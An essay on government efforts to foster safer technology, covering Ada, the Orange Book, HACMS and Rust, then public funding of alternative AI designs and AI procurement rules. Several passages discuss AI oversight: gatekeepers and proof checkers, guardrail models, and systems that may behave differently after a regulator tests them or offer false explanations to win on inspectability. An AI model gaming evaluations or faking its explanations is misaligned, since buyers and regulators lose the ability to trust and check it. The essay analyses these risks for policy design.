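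The machines worked, and the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised them in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), particularly for the speed they gained by running many processors at once. But hardly anyone bought them, because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic was no longer worth its price. A follow-up project moved the software onto standard computers.

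Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research for the benefit of the world and that commercial success was never the goal. The project did reasonably well as research. But as an attempt to change which kind of computer people used, it had a serious gap, because no customer had a problem that only these machines could solve.

### The Pentagon's own programming language

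The US Department of Defense had the customers that ICOT lacked. In the 1970s its projects used an estimated 450 or more programming languages and dialects, which made software expensive to maintain. It commissioned a single replacement, Ada, and introduced it in 1980. Ada's compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, catches many mistakes before the program runs. For example, if a programmer declares heights in feet and heights in metres as different types, the compiler reports an error when the program tries to add them. From 1987 the department required Ada for new software.

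The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that Ada gave weapon systems better software at a lower lifetime cost, although the committee admitted that the data alone couldn't prove it. By then the US Department of Defense had about 50 million lines of Ada in such systems. The language hardly spread outside defence and a few similar fields, such as aviation. It accounted for about 2 per cent of American computer applications, and only 6 of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it.

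Usable Ada compilers arrived several years after the language, and even then they were slow, unreliable and expensive. Companies that tried Ada in the mid-1980s often chose another language, trained their staff in it and never reconsidered Ada. Some later picked C or C++ even when their own technical evaluation favoured Ada, because those languages had more tools and more programmers. Early versions of Ada were also designed for software that was written entirely in Ada and controlled the whole machine, so a company couldn't easily add a single Ada component to an existing program.

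Project teams inside the department needed a waiver to use another language, but many ignored the procedure. According to the journalist John Keller, software engineers also resisted the mandate on principle, because they wanted to choose a language on its merits.

The committee advised the department either to keep the requirement for weapon systems and spend about $15 million a year on tools and support, or to drop it entirely. Emmett Paige, the responsible assistant secretary, ended the requirement on 29 April 1997, having argued that ["Ada will compete better without the mandate"]. The following year, Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the office that promoted the language, with a budget of about $4 million a year, was preparing to close. Ada survives in aircraft, railways and weapons, where errors can kill people and projects last for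 decades.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

The Pentagon also tried to create a market for secure computers. In 1983 it published criteria for rating them, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a mathematical model of the security rules and a formal argument that the design satisfied them. The government evaluated products free of charge, but manufacturers paid for the extra engineering.

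A 1987 policy required federal agencies to bring shared systems that held sensitive information up to level C2 within five years, and officials shortened this to "C2 by '92". C2 was a modest standard. Each user had to log in separately, owners could control who read their files, and the system kept a record of what people did.

Security evaluation was too slow to keep up with the computer industry. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 and received a C2 security rating for it in July 1995, two months after releasing the next version. The rating also applied only to a computer with no network connection. An agency that wanted a certified product therefore had to buy an old one and use it offline.

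The highest ratings attracted very few products. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system intended for A1, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers. The Defense Department replaced the criteria with an international scheme in 2002. The policy may have helped to spread inexpensive improvements such as logins, file permissions and activity records, which are now standard in ordinary operating systems, but it did not create a market for the systems with the strongest guarantees.

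### The network the government ordered

From August 1990, federal agencies buying new network equipment had to ask for products that followed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of international standards. The aim was more to make equipment from different manufacturers compatible than to improve safety. The government provided no special budget because it expected ordinary purchases to create the market.

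OSI's rival was TCP/IP, the set of protocols behind the internet. TCP/IP already worked, came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and connected users to a rapidly growing network. Agencies could get waivers from the OSI rule, which covered what they bought more than what they used. Some bought OSI products to comply and kept using TCP/IP. The number of computers on the internet grew from about 300,000 in late 1990 to more than 6 million in mid-1995. In 1995 the government also allowed agencies to specify TCP/IP instead of OSI.

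The Defense Department had paid for the development of TCP/IP, and on 1 January 1983 it required every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, to use it. The order worked because the department controlled the whole network, which had only a few hundred computers, and could cut off anyone who refused. In 1990 the government was one customer among many and could not cut off the rest of the market.

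A small share of demand also makes the other problems worse. Suppose a good compiler costs $20 million to develop. That is $20 each for a million users, but $1,000 each for 20,000. The smaller market gets fewer tools, and gets them later, and each delay gives the next project a better reason to ask for a waiver. The Pentagon's influence fell because the commercial software market had grown so much faster than the Pentagon's own need for software, which the National Research Council noted had not shrunk.

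### A helicopter that attackers couldn't take over

In 2012 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that resist hacking. At the start, professional attackers easily took control of an ordinary quadcopter. The researchers then rewrote its most important software using programming languages that rule out common errors and seL4, the verified operating-system kernel.

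They applied the same methods to Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put the seL4 kernel on the mission computer and used it to divide the software into separate compartments, because proving all of the software correct would have been far too expensive. The kernel strictly limited what each compartment could reach, so much of the old software could stay, including an ordinary operating system that ran the camera.

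The attackers had six weeks, detailed knowledge of the system, and control of the camera's compartment from the start. They could crash the software in that compartment, but they could not get out of it or interfere with the flight. One team's failure doesn't prove that an attack is impossible, and the proof of seL4 assumes that the hardware works as described. Still, this was a harder test than most attackers could pose, and the system did much better than the original quadcopter.

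HACMS succeeded as a demonstration, but verified kernels remain uncommon outside defence and other specialised fields. The programme's most useful result may be its retrofitting method, in which engineers secure the base of an existing system and then replace the riskiest compartments one by one. AI-written proofs should reduce the work each replacement takes.

### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages have spread much further. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a list or use a piece of memory after giving it up, and attackers exploit such errors to take control of a computer. Older memory-safe languages, such as Java, prevent these errors partly by running checks and reclaiming unused memory while the program runs, which can make it slower or less predictable. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each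 piece of data and normally rejects code that could use the data unsafely. The finished program runs about as fast as one in C.

Rust began in 2006 as the personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser. Mozilla began sponsoring Rust in 2009 and used it to write an experimental browser engine, which gave the designers demanding users long before the language was stable. Parts of that engine later went into Firefox. By 2020, when Mozilla laid off many of the people involved, the language was already useful to other companies, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon helped set up a foundation to support it. This is close to what the theory of protected niches recommends, although a private organisation provided the protection.

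Google began using Rust for the Android operating system in 2021. It wrote more and more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, but did not rewrite the existing code. This works surprisingly well because old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. Suppose programmers add 30 memory flaws a year, and half of the remaining flaws disappear every two years. The total settles at about 100. If all new code is memory-safe from then on, about 13 flaws remain after six years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

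Android's actual record is similar. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of its security flaws in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The number of such flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In November 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on 5 million lines containing a single flaw, which Google found before release. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the difference is very large. Rust does not prevent other kinds of mistake, such as forgetting to check a password.

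Rust also saved developers work. At Google, substantial changes written in Rust had to be withdrawn about a quarter as often as those in C++ and took about 25 per cent less time to review. A company could therefore choose Rust even if it cared little about security.

Governments mostly began recommending memory-safe languages such as Rust after Rust had proved itself. The US National Security Agency did so in 2022 and the White House in 2024. Their advice may persuade slower organisations to switch, but it can't explain Android's improvement, which was well under way by then. Rust is stronger evidence that nurturing an alternative can work than that governments are good at doing it.

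### Adoption piece by piece

The most useful difference between these cases is how much a user had to change before getting any benefit:

| Technology | Smallest useful step | What an early user got |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble-bed reactor | A whole power station, with its own fuel supply | Extra safety, but dearer and less reliable electricity |
| Fifth Generation | New machines and new programs | Fast logic programs, with few uses for them |
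| Early Ada | Often all the software on a machine | Fewer errors, but poor and expensive tools |
| High Orange Book ratings | A complete evaluated system | Strong security, but few features |
| OSI | New network software at both ends | Connections to few other users |
| HACMS | A secure base under existing software | Protection for the most important functions |
| Rust | One component | Fewer flaws at about the same speed |

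A small first step limits what a buyer can lose. It also lets engineers learn from many cheap attempts, as Danish turbine makers did, and lets the new technology use the established one's tools and products. Rust programs can call C code, so the large body of existing C software helped Rust spread, whereas it was an obstacle for early Ada.

Piecemeal adoption leaves the risky technology in use for years beside the safer one. That is tolerable where each replacement removes some of the danger, as in Android, or where a barrier contains what remains, as in the helicopter. Piecemeal adoption would not help with a reactor, because adding part of a pebble-bed core to a water-cooled reactor would not make it safe.

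Timing also matters. The 1995 revision of Ada worked much better with other languages, and a good free compiler appeared at about the same time. But by then most companies had already built their software around C and C++, and their programmers had made careers in those languages.

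## What have governments already paid for in alternative AI designs?

Since 2024 the British, Canadian and German governments have funded AI designs that depart in some way from the dominant approach. These programmes are too new to show whether a safer design can spread, but the British one has already changed course, and its managers have explained why.

### Britain's gatekeeper plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024. The plan was a version of guaranteed safe AI. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA first wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify the AI's output before anyone relied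 on it.

In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, some researchers would build tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, others would train AI to use them, and others would test the results in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to the agency's funding page, a single non-profit with strong governance and security was to receive £18 million for the training work. ARIA first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

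This plan was unusual more for how people would use AI than for how developers would build it. Ammann describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. A grid operator would still have depended on a large neural network, but would have received a verified schedule for its power stations instead of open-ended access to a general assistant.

Gatekeepers could have spread in either of the ways Smith and Raven describe. Companies might have chosen them in order to use AI where mistakes are expensive, which would be fit-and-conform, or governments might have agreed to require them, which would be stretch-and-transform.

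### What ARIA changed

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, when applications were about to close. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general models would soon gain many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject all the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

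ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In 2026 it also dropped a planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although the first-phase projects will continue until their scheduled end. In one of them, a team modelling the supply of medicines has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives another reason for dropping the second phase. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to supply AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but concluded that this assumption was wrong. A gatekeeper does little to protect the public if anyone can use a similar model without one.

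Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new thesis starts from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. ARIA is paying for open-source tools that would let large numbers of agents produce code together with proofs that it is correct. The tools should also cover systems that contain a neural network, such as a power-grid controller, for which an ordinary proof may be out of reach. One method uses a function $V$ that measures how far the grid's state, $x_t$, is from normal. If engineers can show that

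$$V(x_{t+1}) \leq 0.99\,V(x_t)$$

at every step, the distance shrinks by at least 1 per cent each time, so the grid always returns towards normal. An AI system can do the hard work of finding $V$, and a small trusted program can check it.

In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each system. The plan closely resembles HACMS, the American programme that secured the helicopter, except that AI would do much of the proving. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

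### Overtaken or well adapted?

Arguably, general models made the specialised AI look unnecessary before ARIA had chosen anyone to build it. Hopes for rules requiring gatekeepers also faded. If the new programme succeeds, verified software will replace ordinary software, but general-purpose agents will write it.

The programme may even strengthen those agents. Dalrymple expects the leading AI companies to train their next models on ARIA's tools. They want difficult new tasks, and a proof checker is hard to fool. Public money would then improve the dominant approach, much as Dutch support for biomass ended up helping coal-fired power stations.

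There is also a strong case that ARIA adapted well. It avoided spending £18 million on abilities that companies were about to supply. Dalrymple's forecast has held up so far, at least for proofs, since general models have become much better at writing ones that a computer can check. ARIA also questioned its own assumptions about what to build and for whom, which is the second-order learning that researchers who study niches rarely found in demonstration projects. Its tools should become more useful as general models improve, whereas a specialised model would have had to keep up with them.

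ARIA probably spent the money better than it would have under the original plan, but it gave up the more ambitious aim of changing how people get access to powerful AI. It stopped before it had a general-purpose gatekeeper to test, so its change of plan isn't evidence that gatekeepers don't work.

The sudden change may also make researchers hesitate to build a team around an unfashionable design, since a funder could drop it after a few conversations. Japanese solar manufacturers, by contrast, could plan factories around a subsidy that shrank on schedule. ARIA limited the damage by honouring the contracts it had already signed.

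The new plan also depends more on the leading models. Ammann lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if the model that wrote it can't be steered, but ARIA also wants AI to help write the specifications, which people would still have to review carefully.

### Canada and Germany back Scientist AI

Support for LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, comes closer to backing a different design. LawZero began in June 2025 with a reported US$30 million from donors, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put the total at more than US$35 million by August 2025. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology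 Alliance* (2026). Canada also signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which planned to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

On 16 September 2026 the two governments committed up to C$300 million (about US$216 million), or six times what LawZero had raised by the previous August. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that the money will pay for more researchers and a large computing facility, part of it in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin.

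The words "up to" mean that C$300 million is the maximum. An Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), describes the two governments as splitting the cost but doesn't give each one's share. Neither that report nor Fortin's mentions any technical milestones that LawZero must reach to receive the full amount. Milestones would be useful because much of the plan is untested. A good early one would be to train a small Predictor and an ordinary model with the same amount of computation and compare them.

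Descriptions of the project's aim differ. LawZero (2026) said the money would fund a "fundamentally new form" of advanced AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article, calls Scientist AI an alternative to the leading models but says it will first be used to block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. A year before the public funding, LawZero (2025) also mentioned scientific research and drug discovery as possible uses. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

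Both descriptions can be true, but a guardrail would make the dominant approach safer rather than replace it. Its customers would all be customers for the dominant approach too, and if the guardrail works well, companies will probably trust agents with more tasks.

The guardrail could also help LawZero develop a research assistant that replaces agents in some laboratories. A company that runs thousands of agents has a good reason to pay for a system that prevents expensive mistakes, and LawZero could put the income and experience toward the assistant. However, a guardrail has to check many small actions quickly and cheaply, while a scientist might be willing to wait an hour for a good explanation. Success as a guardrail would be only modest evidence that Scientist AI can work as a research assistant, so the two governments should ask for separate results on each.

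Both governments support AI projects other than LawZero. The Government of Canada (2025) finalised an investment in a C$725 million project to give Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, more computing power. Both countries also want to depend less on foreign technology, which helps explain why part of LawZero's computing facility will be in Canada. Voters may find that goal easier to support than safety research, but a government that mainly wants a domestic AI industry could be satisfied with a model built with the dominant approach.

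### Germany's search for the next paradigm

SPRIND, the German innovation agency, explicitly wants to find a successor to today's AI. SPRIND's *THE VISION* (2026) invited teams with new architectures or training methods to enter its Next Frontier AI Challenge, and excluded gradual improvements to existing designs. The goal is to create at least three European laboratories that can compete with the world's leading ones. SPRIND received applications from more than 30 countries and chose ten teams in July 2026. A jury will narrow the field twice:

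| Stage | Number of teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3, until autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

The maximum comes to €124.5 million, close to the advertised budget of €125 million. A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million without giving up any shares in its company.

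The staged design is sensible for a government that doesn't know which idea will work. It first gives small amounts to many ideas, and saves most of the money for those that look best after some testing. This should avoid the mistake of the American and German wind programmes that put so much money into a few giant turbines.

To qualify, teams had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on an essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to keep learning. Neither SPRIND's launch article nor its announcement of the ten teams mentions safety as a criterion, so the competition could produce a new paradigm that is no safer than the current one.

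Some of the qualifying improvements could make AI harder to control. Several teams are working on systems that keep learning while people use them, so a system may behave differently a few months after a regulator tests it. A model that needs a tenth as much data might recover dangerous knowledge from a tenth as much text, which would weaken the protection that O'Brien and colleagues obtained by filtering biology documents out of the training data. If training took a tenth as much energy, more groups could train models in buildings that are harder to notice.

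Other entries may happen to be safer. One kind of model in the competition works directly on streams of measurements from machines and other physical systems, and would probably be much narrower than a general assistant. But the jury could pass over a design whose main advantage is safety. Guide Labs' concept layer makes a language model somewhat more readable with few drawbacks, but it doesn't make the model ten times more efficient, so it would qualify only if the jury accepted readability as an essential measure.

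SPRIND could correct this without starting again. The jury already reviews every team between stages and could also ask for an independent assessment of how easily people can understand, test and confine each design.

### Alternatives and safeguards

Public grants for "AI safety" often go to work on existing models. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, began in 2025 with £15.9 million from an international group of public and private funders, including ARIA. The Government of Canada (2025) announced a C$1 million contribution. The project offers researchers grants, computing time and private investment for work that makes advanced systems more transparent and responsive to human oversight.

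The two kinds of funding differ in what a user would do if the research succeeded. If the Alignment Project succeeded, a hospital would keep its general assistant and have better reasons to trust it. A laboratory might use a good research assistant from LawZero instead of an agent.

By this test, ARIA's programme is now mixed. A water company might replace its ordinary firewall with a verified one, but this would replace unsafe software, not the AI that wrote it. A winner of the SPRIND competition could replace the dominant approach without being any safer.

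### What these budgets can buy

The British programme, the LawZero commitment and the German competition total less than US$500 million, spread over several years. Ineffable Intelligence, one of the new private laboratories in London, raised more than twice as much in a single round. Kembery estimates that the public money might not pay for training even one model much larger than GPT-4. SPRIND doesn't expect its prize money to be enough either, so it plans to help each of the three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors.

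Salaries alone can use up much of a budget like LawZero's. If 200 employees cost US$250,000 each per year, they would take US$200 million of its US$216 million in four years, leaving US$16 million for computers. LawZero can afford to have a large team or train large models, but not both for long.

The money is enough to measure how much performance a design gives up at modest scale. Researchers could train the new design and an ordinary model at several sizes, as Guide Labs did with its concept layer, and see whether the performance gap grows with size. Ten such comparisons at US$2 million each would use less than a tenth of LawZero's funding. A small gap would give other funders a reason to pay for a larger test, although some weaknesses may appear only in much larger models.

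Modest budgets can also achieve a lot when they fund tools that anyone can copy. Once ARIA's researchers have built a good proof library, another user costs almost nothing, and general models can do more of the work each year. Funding such tools is a better use of limited public money than trying to outspend the leading companies on computing power.

So far these programmes resemble the American solar research of the 1970s and 1980s more than Germany's later price supports, which created a large market. AI researchers may also have less time than solar researchers did. ARIA's plan was out of date within two years, and the SPRIND winners will have to compete with the models of late 2028, not those leading when they applied.

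Research funding doesn't provide customers either. ARIA's cybersecurity competition judged applicants partly on whether they could get their software widely used, but a research agency doesn't run a power grid or hospitals that could use it.

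## Can procurement and standards create demand for safer designs?

ARIA and SPRIND can pay for the development of a new kind of AI, but someone else has to buy it. Governments buy technology for the hospitals, courts and tax offices they run, and they also commission standards that private customers rely on. Both purchasing and standards could bring a safer design its first sales. Whether they do depends largely on whether the rules reward the design itself or only its documentation.

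### How a buyer can influence a supplier

Buyers can set a minimum requirement that suppliers must meet to bid. If a hospital accepts only models whose predictions a doctor can trace, the supplier of an opaque model must change it or lose the sale. But suppliers gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, and if none can meet it, the hospital has to waive it or go without a model.

When a buyer awards points for how easy a model is to inspect, every improvement raises the bid's score, so a supplier can make up for a higher price or slightly lower accuracy. This suits a buyer who doesn't know what suppliers can offer.

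Neither method helps much when the product doesn't exist yet. Pre-commercial procurement is meant for that case. A public buyer pays several suppliers to develop competing prototypes, drops the weakest at each stage, and then holds a separate tender for the finished product.

In an advance market commitment, the buyer promises to purchase a product if it passes a test. Suppose a readable system for hospital admissions would cost £10 million to develop, and the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of earning £20 million from it. The expected income is £6 million, so the developer doesn't start. If the health service promises to pay £12 million for a system that passes and nothing for one that fails, and the developer thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the expected income is at least £10.8 million, more than the development cost.

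Donors pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Manufacturers had already largely developed those vaccines, so the case is weak evidence that a commitment can lead to a technology that is still far from ready. The buyer also has to write the test before anyone has seen the product.

A regulatory sandbox lets a supplier try out a system under a regulator's supervision and learn what the regulator will accept before paying for full approval. This lowers the cost of being first with a new design. Under the European Union's AI Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act. Each member state should have a sandbox by August 2027. Opaque systems can enter too, so a sandbox favours unfamiliar designs more than safe ones unless the regulator selects for safety.

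### A worked bid

Suppose a housing office wants a system to help rank applications. System A is opaque and system B is interpretable:

| | Performance | Price | Inspectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 92 | 100 | 20 |
| System B | 88 | 83 | 90 |

The price score is the lowest price divided by the bidder's own price, times 100, so B costs about 20 per cent more than A. Let $w$ be the weight on inspectability, and split the remaining weight evenly between performance and price. The total scores are

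$$S_A = 96(1-w) + 20w, \qquad S_B = 85.5(1-w) + 90w$$

B wins when $70w > 10.5(1-w)$, which happens when $w$ is above about 13 per cent. A wins by 88.4 to 86.0 at a weight of 10 per cent, and B wins by 86.4 to 80.8 at 20 per cent. A fairly modest weight is therefore enough for B to win when the performance penalty is small.

A's supplier could respond by adding a screen that displays a reason for each ranking. If the evaluators like the screen and raise A's inspectability score to 70, B wins only if inspectability has a weight of more than 34 per cent. Unless someone checks whether the displayed reasons are the real ones, false reasons would earn A the same score.

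An extremely low price also distorts the result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Next to a bid of $1, any normal price scores almost zero. If A's supplier bid $1, B would need a weight of about 43 per cent. The housing office could avoid this by comparing the likely cost over five years, including the price after the introductory offer ends.

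A minimum inspectability score of 60 would exclude the original system A at any price but admit A with the explanation screen added. The office therefore needs to define inspectability carefully before it debates how much weight to give it.

### Prescribing a design or a result

A design standard specifies how to build the product. It might require a points table with no more than 15 facts. A performance standard specifies what the product must achieve, for example that in 95 of 100 test cases, trained staff can predict how the output will change.

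Compliance with design standards is easy to check, but the standards can keep out better designs. From 1940 until 1983, American rules effectively required cars to have sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form one unit. Carmakers couldn't sell the replaceable-bulb halogen headlamps that were common in Europe. A rule requiring points tables would similarly exclude the additive model for pneumonia, which uses curves, and anything more readable that researchers invent later.

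Performance standards leave engineers free to find a better method, but they also give companies an incentive to design products just to pass the test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Tests are also a poor way to show that a disaster is rare. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, the chance of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. To be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure, under conditions that match real use. For rare and severe harms, a rule about the design may be more reliable. For example, the rule could require that a small verified program can override the controller of a water tank. Performance rules work better for accuracy and ease of use, which a buyer can measure quickly.

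### Europe has duties but few standards

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any US purchasing rule to legally requiring readable systems. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Suppliers of systems for these uses must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it.

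These duties specify results. An interpretable model meets many of them with little extra work, while the supplier of an opaque model has to do more to comply, so the Act could give interpretable models a cost advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how much transparency is required. The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards and presumes that systems meeting those standards comply with the law.

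Most of the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures, including skipping the final vote on a draft that had done well in public consultation.

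Legislators then postponed the duties, partly because the standards were missing. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased. Suppliers of interpretable models must wait at least another year for any demand the duties might create.

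By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The standard applies from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company manages quality, so a company that makes opaque models can meet it about as easily as one that makes interpretable models.

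The unfinished standard on human oversight could matter more. The draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, has sections on reviewing decisions afterwards, on alerts that prompt a person to step in, and on ways to disregard, override or reverse an output. It also covers tools for interpreting outputs and tests for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A supplier could add nearly all of this to an existing opaque model. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, describes the standards as a way to translate the law into "concrete processes and workflows", which also suggests that they will mostly produce safeguards.

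The transparency standard could favour a different design if it required explanations to match what the model does. The German engineering association VDE cites a definition of explainability as the "level of understanding" of how a system reached a result, which leaves room for a weak requirement. The outcome will depend largely on who drafts the standard. The Dutch energy platforms show the risk of letting established companies fill most of the seats. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about the drafting process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

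### American rules on buying AI

The White House budget office, OMB, sets purchasing rules for most federal agencies, with exceptions for national security. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) strongly encourages agencies to specify the performance they need and leave the method to the supplier. Any independent evaluation must use data the agency has chosen, preferably data the supplier can't see, which makes it harder to tailor a system to the test.

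The memorandum is neutral about design. It only encourages agencies to obtain documents that help explain a system, and it defines explainability as the ability to provide evidence or reasons for an output. An added explanation tool might well satisfy that definition. Agencies give no credit to a slightly less accurate system for being readable unless they include inspectability in their own tenders.

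Its rules against dependence on one supplier may help alternative designs more. Under these rules, contracts should let an agency move its data and models elsewhere, and agencies should look for new suppliers where appropriate. An agency that can switch easily risks less by trying an unfamiliar design.

A companion memorandum on "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or housing, calls for testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. A general-purpose model can satisfy all of these safeguards.

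OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires mostly paperwork. It carries out an executive order by President Trump against what the order calls "woke AI", and it asks that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, an agency must request a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about outputs, which can be a general email inbox. The rules cover every large language model an agency buys, but they cover other kinds of AI only if the agency chooses. The seller of a points table may therefore avoid the paperwork, which is a small and apparently unintended advantage.

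The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, added its own clause on 19 October 2026. The clause applies to chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers must give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens a model's safety limits, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time.

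In one respect, the clause does favour models that outsiders can examine. Suppliers don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to models whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and data. The exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the parameters. Full publication helps researchers study a model, but the neural network can still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

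### Fifty years of explaining credit refusals

Consumer credit offers the best evidence of the long-run effects of a duty to explain. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons if they ask. The rules that followed also treated statistically validated scoring more favourably in some respects than a loan officer's judgement. Credit-scoring researcher Lyn Thomas later credited the Act with ensuring that lenders fully accepted statistical scoring.

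A points table makes the duty to explain a refusal easy to fulfil. The official commentary on the rules suggests comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 25 for time in the current job, while people who only just passed average 40 and 30. The shortfalls are 30 and 5, so payment history is the main reason for the refusal. This explanation accurately reflects how the model works because the total score is the sum of the points.

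Many lenders still use such models. The FICO score, the best-known credit score in the United States, still comes from scorecards. When its competitor VantageScore used machine learning in 2017 to assess people with short credit histories, it built the patterns it found into scorecards. Other lenders use more complex models. The online lending platform Upstart reported in 2020 that its models used more than 1,600 variables, and the same duty to give reasons applies to those loans. There is little good public data on how many lenders use each kind of model, so it is hard to say which group is growing faster.

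The law could not hold lenders to simple models because it requires them to give reasons for their decisions, and software can generate reasons for any model. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. However, lenders still choose which model to use.

The law is also not the only reason some scorecards remain in use. They are cheap, bank supervisors understand them, and interpretable models often match opaque ones on this kind of data. The duty to explain probably strengthened a niche that already suited them. Using such a duty to create a niche for interpretable models would be much harder in open-ended language work, where none performs nearly as well as opaque models.

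European courts have required fuller explanations. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. An interpretable model makes such an explanation easier to produce, but someone still has to put it into words.

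### How large a customer is the state?

No good direct measure exists of governments' share of demand for AI, but their other spending gives a rough idea. Public purchases are about 13 per cent of GDP in the rich countries of the OECD. The research company Gartner put governments' spending on information technology at about $590 billion in 2023, also around 13 per cent of the world total. If governments buy AI in the same proportion as other technology, they account for about an eighth of demand.

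This is probably too high for the leading general models. Many of their customers are consumers and software companies, and some agencies have paid only $1 for access. The eighth is also divided among thousands of buyers in different countries. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 2 per cent of the world total. The Pentagon's experience with Ada suggests that a buyer of that size can sustain a separate product but can't redirect the industry.

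Public buyers' share of the market is much larger in some fields. Courts, police forces and benefit offices are public almost everywhere, and so are most hospitals and schools in many countries. A group of health services that agreed on one specification for admission models could make up most of the market in its region. Procurement can therefore do more to create demand for a narrow or interpretable system in one of these fields than for a rival to general-purpose agents.

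### Waivers, false explanations and politics

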